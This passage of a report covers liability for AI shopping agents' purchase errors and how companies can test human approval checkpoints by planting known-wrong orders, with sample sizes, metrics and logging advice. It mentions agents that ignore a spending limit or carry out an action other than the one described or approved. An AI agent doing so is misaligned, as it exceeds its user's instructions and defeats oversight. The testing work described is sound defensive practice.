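- The customer has first tried to return the goods, where possible.

If a claim succeeds, the protection covers the whole charge and other reasonable costs that the error caused. American Express may reject claims based on "subjective or non-verifiable" requests, such as one for the "best" hotel.

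For the order of paper, a lot depends on which statement counts as the authenticated intent. If the manager authenticated "10 boxes" and the agent later bought 100, she has the kind of claim the protection describes. If she approved a final screen that listed 100 boxes, American Express could argue that the purchase matched her intent. If she typed 100 by mistake, the agent made no error.

ChatGPT Wallet may show this difference. It is the first service to integrate American Express's system for agent purchases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). But it asks users to approve the items and total for each purchase, so a user who doesn't notice a wrong quantity creates a record of agreeing to it.

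OpenAI promises that Wallet users keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Newsroom America gives the example of a defective item, which isn't an agent's mistake. Chargeflow reports that under OpenAI's terms, the company won't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details that they saw, and Wallet requests approval again if an important detail changes.

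Visa makes a vaguer promise in *Build a future where we trust AI agents to shop and buy*, offering to "help provide access to post-purchase protections, such as dispute resolution". But according to Chargeflow, the October 2026 edition of Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The provider must buy only within the user's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa hasn't created a separate procedure for disputes about agents. A network's rules can't remove a consumer's rights under Regulation Z, though they may influence how a bank handles a claim.

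Mastercard issues special payment tokens to registered agents and records what the user meant to buy, but Chargeflow found no published rules on how Mastercard will handle disputes about those purchases. Some banks avoid such disputes by refusing the payment. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers customers have given them.

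None of these promises requires the provider to pay for its agent's mistakes. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that shift some losses to the provider, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS.

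## Testing whether a checkpoint catches errors

Refunds and card disputes are slow and uncertain, so a company whose agent places orders needs to know how many wrong orders its confirmation screen stops. It can find out by showing users orders it knows are wrong, without letting any go through, and counting how many of them the users refuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors "canaries" and regard a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgment has declined. A single miss could also come from bad luck or a confusing prompt, so a useful test needs many carefully placed errors.

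### Running the test

The company should first list the errors that would cost its users the most. Complaints and refund requests reveal errors that users eventually noticed, and research on agents suggests others. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in when an agent ignored a $100 limit for shoes or acted too early. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common fault was that the agent described one action but carried out another.

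The list should also include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. People may not share this weakness, but a company could check by leaving out the line that says a sale is final.

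Each planted error needs a clear right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed as they used an agent, and one participant noticed an error but considered it acceptable. An order for 100 boxes of paper is a good test item if the user typed 10, but a slightly expensive hotel in a better location is a poor one because the user might be happy with it.

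The planted errors should also resemble ones the agent might make. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes testing an AI reviewer on financial summaries that contained wrong figures, such as a number with two digits swapped or one from the wrong period. The equivalents in an order would be 21 boxes instead of 12, or last month's quantity. It's best to plant several types of error and report the results for each separately, because they can differ greatly between types. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another.

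The company then mixes the planted orders with routine ones. If planted orders appear too often, users will be more alert than they normally are. But at one planted error per 200 prompts, a test with 460 planted errors takes 92,000 prompts. A small company may have to plant errors more often and accept that its measured catch rate is probably too high.

Software has to stop every planted error from taking effect. Anthropic only had to change the displayed text of a command, but a shopping service has to do more. If the user approves a planted order for 100 boxes, the software should stop it, show the correct order and ask again. If it silently bought the correct 10 boxes instead, it would carry out an order the user hadn't approved, which checkpoints are supposed to prevent.

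To measure fatigue, the company should randomly assign each user's planted error to, say, the 1st, 10th or 50th prompt. In live use, people who place few orders never reach the 50th prompt, so a fair comparison includes only users who placed at least 50 orders.

The software should record every decision, including those on routine orders, along with the versions of the model and the screen. Yan checked that each of the 121 complete submissions for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* contained exactly 18 different actions and came from a consistent software version. Participants also saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." This helps separate users who missed an error from those who saw it and didn't mind.

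### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of planted errors that users refuse or correct |
| Wrongful refusals | The share of correct actions that users refuse |
| Decision time | The time between the prompt appearing and the user's answer |
| Edits | The share of prompts at which users change the action, with a separate count of changes that fix an error |
| Prompts per task | The average number of times the agent interrupts the user during one task |
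| Loss that got through | The total loss that the approved errors would have caused |

The catch rate and the wrongful refusals belong together. Suppose three reviewers each see 200 orders, 20 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong orders refused | Correct orders refused | Approval rate | Catch rate minus wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 18 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 90% | 89 points |
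| Refuses 20 orders at random | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 90% | 0 points |
| Refuses everything | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 0% | 0 points |

Neither the approval rate nor the catch rate is enough to judge a checkpoint by itself. Subtracting the rate of wrongful refusals from the catch rate gives a better measure, because a reviewer who approves everything and one who refuses everything both score zero. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, this difference rises from 37 points with the short description to 62 points with the fullest prompt, so the fullest prompt did more than make people refuse everything more often.

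A user can catch most errors and still miss most of the loss. Suppose a company plants ten errors worth $40 each and two worth $2,160 each. A user who catches nine of the $40 errors and neither of the $2,160 errors has a catch rate of 75%, but has prevented only $360 of a possible $4,720 loss.

Reviewers' edits and opinions help test a checkpoint only if the tester also knows which errors were present. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, as summarized by the medical reference service Epocrates, primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients. They submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. The drafts they edited could still have contained the error.

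*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring mental effort and how well people recover from errors, not just whether an approval step exists.

### How many planted errors are enough

Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. With a catch rate of p and n planted errors, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

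The estimated share of people who caught the command is 13.6%, with an interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. If only 100 people had taken part and 14 had caught it, the interval would have been about 7% to 21%. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for any difference between paid testers and ordinary users.

Comparing two prompts takes more data than most people expect. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe actions with the fullest prompt and 32.5% with the chronological log. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs this many unsafe decisions for each prompt:

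n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.242 and p₂ = 0.325, n is about 460 for each prompt. The study had 120, which gave it only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. Its uncertain result is therefore weak evidence for or against the fullest prompt.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. In the study, each volunteer made six decisions about unsafe actions, and a careless person will tend to miss several. If m is the number of planted errors per person and r is the correlation between one person's decisions, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. For six errors per person:

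| Correlation between one person's decisions | Unsafe decisions per prompt | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 154 |

A company with many users can avoid this problem by planting one error per person, as Anthropic did.

Measuring wrongful refusals also requires a large enough sample. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the fullest prompt reduced approvals of legitimate actions by 1.7 points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a 10.9-point reduction to a 7.5-point increase. A test this small could therefore miss a rise in refusals that outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

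### The evidence for a claim of human approval

Companies often say that a person approves what their agents do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for that claim. The paper is a working draft sponsored by the nonprofit MLCommons. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, a senior US bank regulator.

An *Agent Reliability Profile* describes how independently one deployed agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The scale of independence runs from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what the action will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

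Under this proposal, a company can claim T2 only if it can show from its logs that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, a more independent level, even if its software is set to ask for approval. For example, an agent counts as T3 if the office manager overseeing it approves every order within a second.

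Hsu and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for a T2 claim:

- how long reviewers take to approve
- how often they edit or reject a proposal
- whether the screen displayed the affected item and the consequence
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the results of habituation tests

In a *habituation test*, software occasionally inserts a materially wrong proposal, blocks it from taking effect, and records whether the reviewer noticed. This test provides the strongest evidence on the list because it directly measures how often reviewers catch errors. Edit and rejection rates have the same weakness as approval rates. Long approval times can also mislead, because a reviewer may leave a prompt open while answering email.

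The draft doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Hsu and colleagues also leave open whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations, and which patterns in a log show careful review.

A company can test its own agent or hire an independent assessor. The assessor still needs the company's approval logs, because a shared test environment can't show how the company's own reviewers behave. In the draft's two examples, a profile lasts for one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A shopping service could sensibly apply the second condition by repeating its test whenever it changes the model or the confirmation screen.

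### Signs that a checkpoint is failing

Between tests, ordinary logs can reveal problems, though most of the signs also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve faster than they could read the text | They look only at the quantity and total | Compare catch rates for fast and slow decisions |
| The catch rate falls as prompts accumulate | The later errors were harder to spot | Place the same errors at random points |
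| A type of prompt never leads to a change | The agent always gets that action right | Plant errors of that type |
| Users stop opening the details of expensive orders | The summary already shows what they need | Plant an error that appears only in the details |
| The agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved | None | Compare each approval with the merchant's record |

A 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read at four words a second. A user who approves it in one second can't have read it all, but may still have seen "10 boxes, $240". Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.

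If a type of prompt never leads to a change, the company should check whether users catch planted errors before deciding what to do. Users who catch them are paying attention, and the prompt may be unnecessary. If users miss them, the prompt takes up time without protecting anyone.

A mismatch between the approved action and the executed one is a software fault. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which concerns the software that connects a model to its tools, describes one cause. If the software keeps only one "current request", a tap on "Approve" can reach a newer request that the user never saw. To prevent this, the software should give each request its own ID and reject any answer that doesn't match an open request. It should also withdraw all open requests when the user stops the agent.

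Testers can check whether the software refuses mismatched or outdated approvals by opening two requests at once, changing a quantity after approval, and approving an order after pressing stop. The software should refuse every time, whereas tests of human attention have to estimate an acceptable failure rate.

### Records that could help in court

A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't show what the user saw, or even that a person answered. A merchant that wants to prove it gave someone an opportunity to correct an order should keep:

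- the screen as the user saw it, including the quantity and total
- the options for changing or cancelling the order, and evidence that they worked
- the times when the prompt appeared and the user answered
- evidence that a person answered, such as a fingerprint check
- an ID that links the answer to the exact order the merchant processed
- any later notice of an error or request to cancel

When the agent's provider shows the prompt, it also holds most of these records, so the merchant would need an agreement to obtain them. A court would also have to decide whether another company's prompt counts under UETA. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms already require an explicit, recorded decision before an agent resumes a consequential action.

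The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives similar advice about automated decisions that affect people. Its *Human review* suggests logging when a reviewer challenges or overrides a decision and what they considered. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ICO's draft guidance emphasizes clear records of how and when a person took part, and expects the review to happen while the decision can still change. A court deciding whether a buyer had a real chance to correct an order might ask similar questions, although the ICO's advice isn't contract law.

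EU and UK law requires the means of correction to be "effective", so test results could help or hurt a merchant legally. Some merchants may therefore prefer not to test, which would leave them with little evidence that their screen works.

### The ethics of planting errors in live use

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, the office manager has not agreed to take part in one. A planted order takes up her time and may make her distrust an agent that works well, and if the block on the order fails, she receives 100 boxes of paper.

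Planted errors also put employees at risk because they are a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that reviewers might start trying to improve their scores. For example, they might refuse anything unusual to avoid missing a planted error. Hsu and colleagues call for labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. A single miss is poor evidence about an individual, since someone who catches 80% of errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining.

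Regulators don't necessarily object to some deception. The ICO's audit advice lists "mystery shopping" as an option, which means giving deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with an AI system. But that advice is for organizations checking their own reviewers, and shoppers haven't agreed to act as reviewers.

A company should therefore ask users whether it may occasionally insert a test order, and reveal each test as soon as the user approves or rejects it. It should not plant errors when a purchase is urgent or when a delay could make the user miss the last seat on a flight.

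Telling users about the tests will probably make them more careful. If the company warns only the people in a short trial, it will overestimate how many errors everyone else catches. Warning all users and continuing to plant errors makes the extra care part of the protection. Feedback may also help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain some of that improvement.
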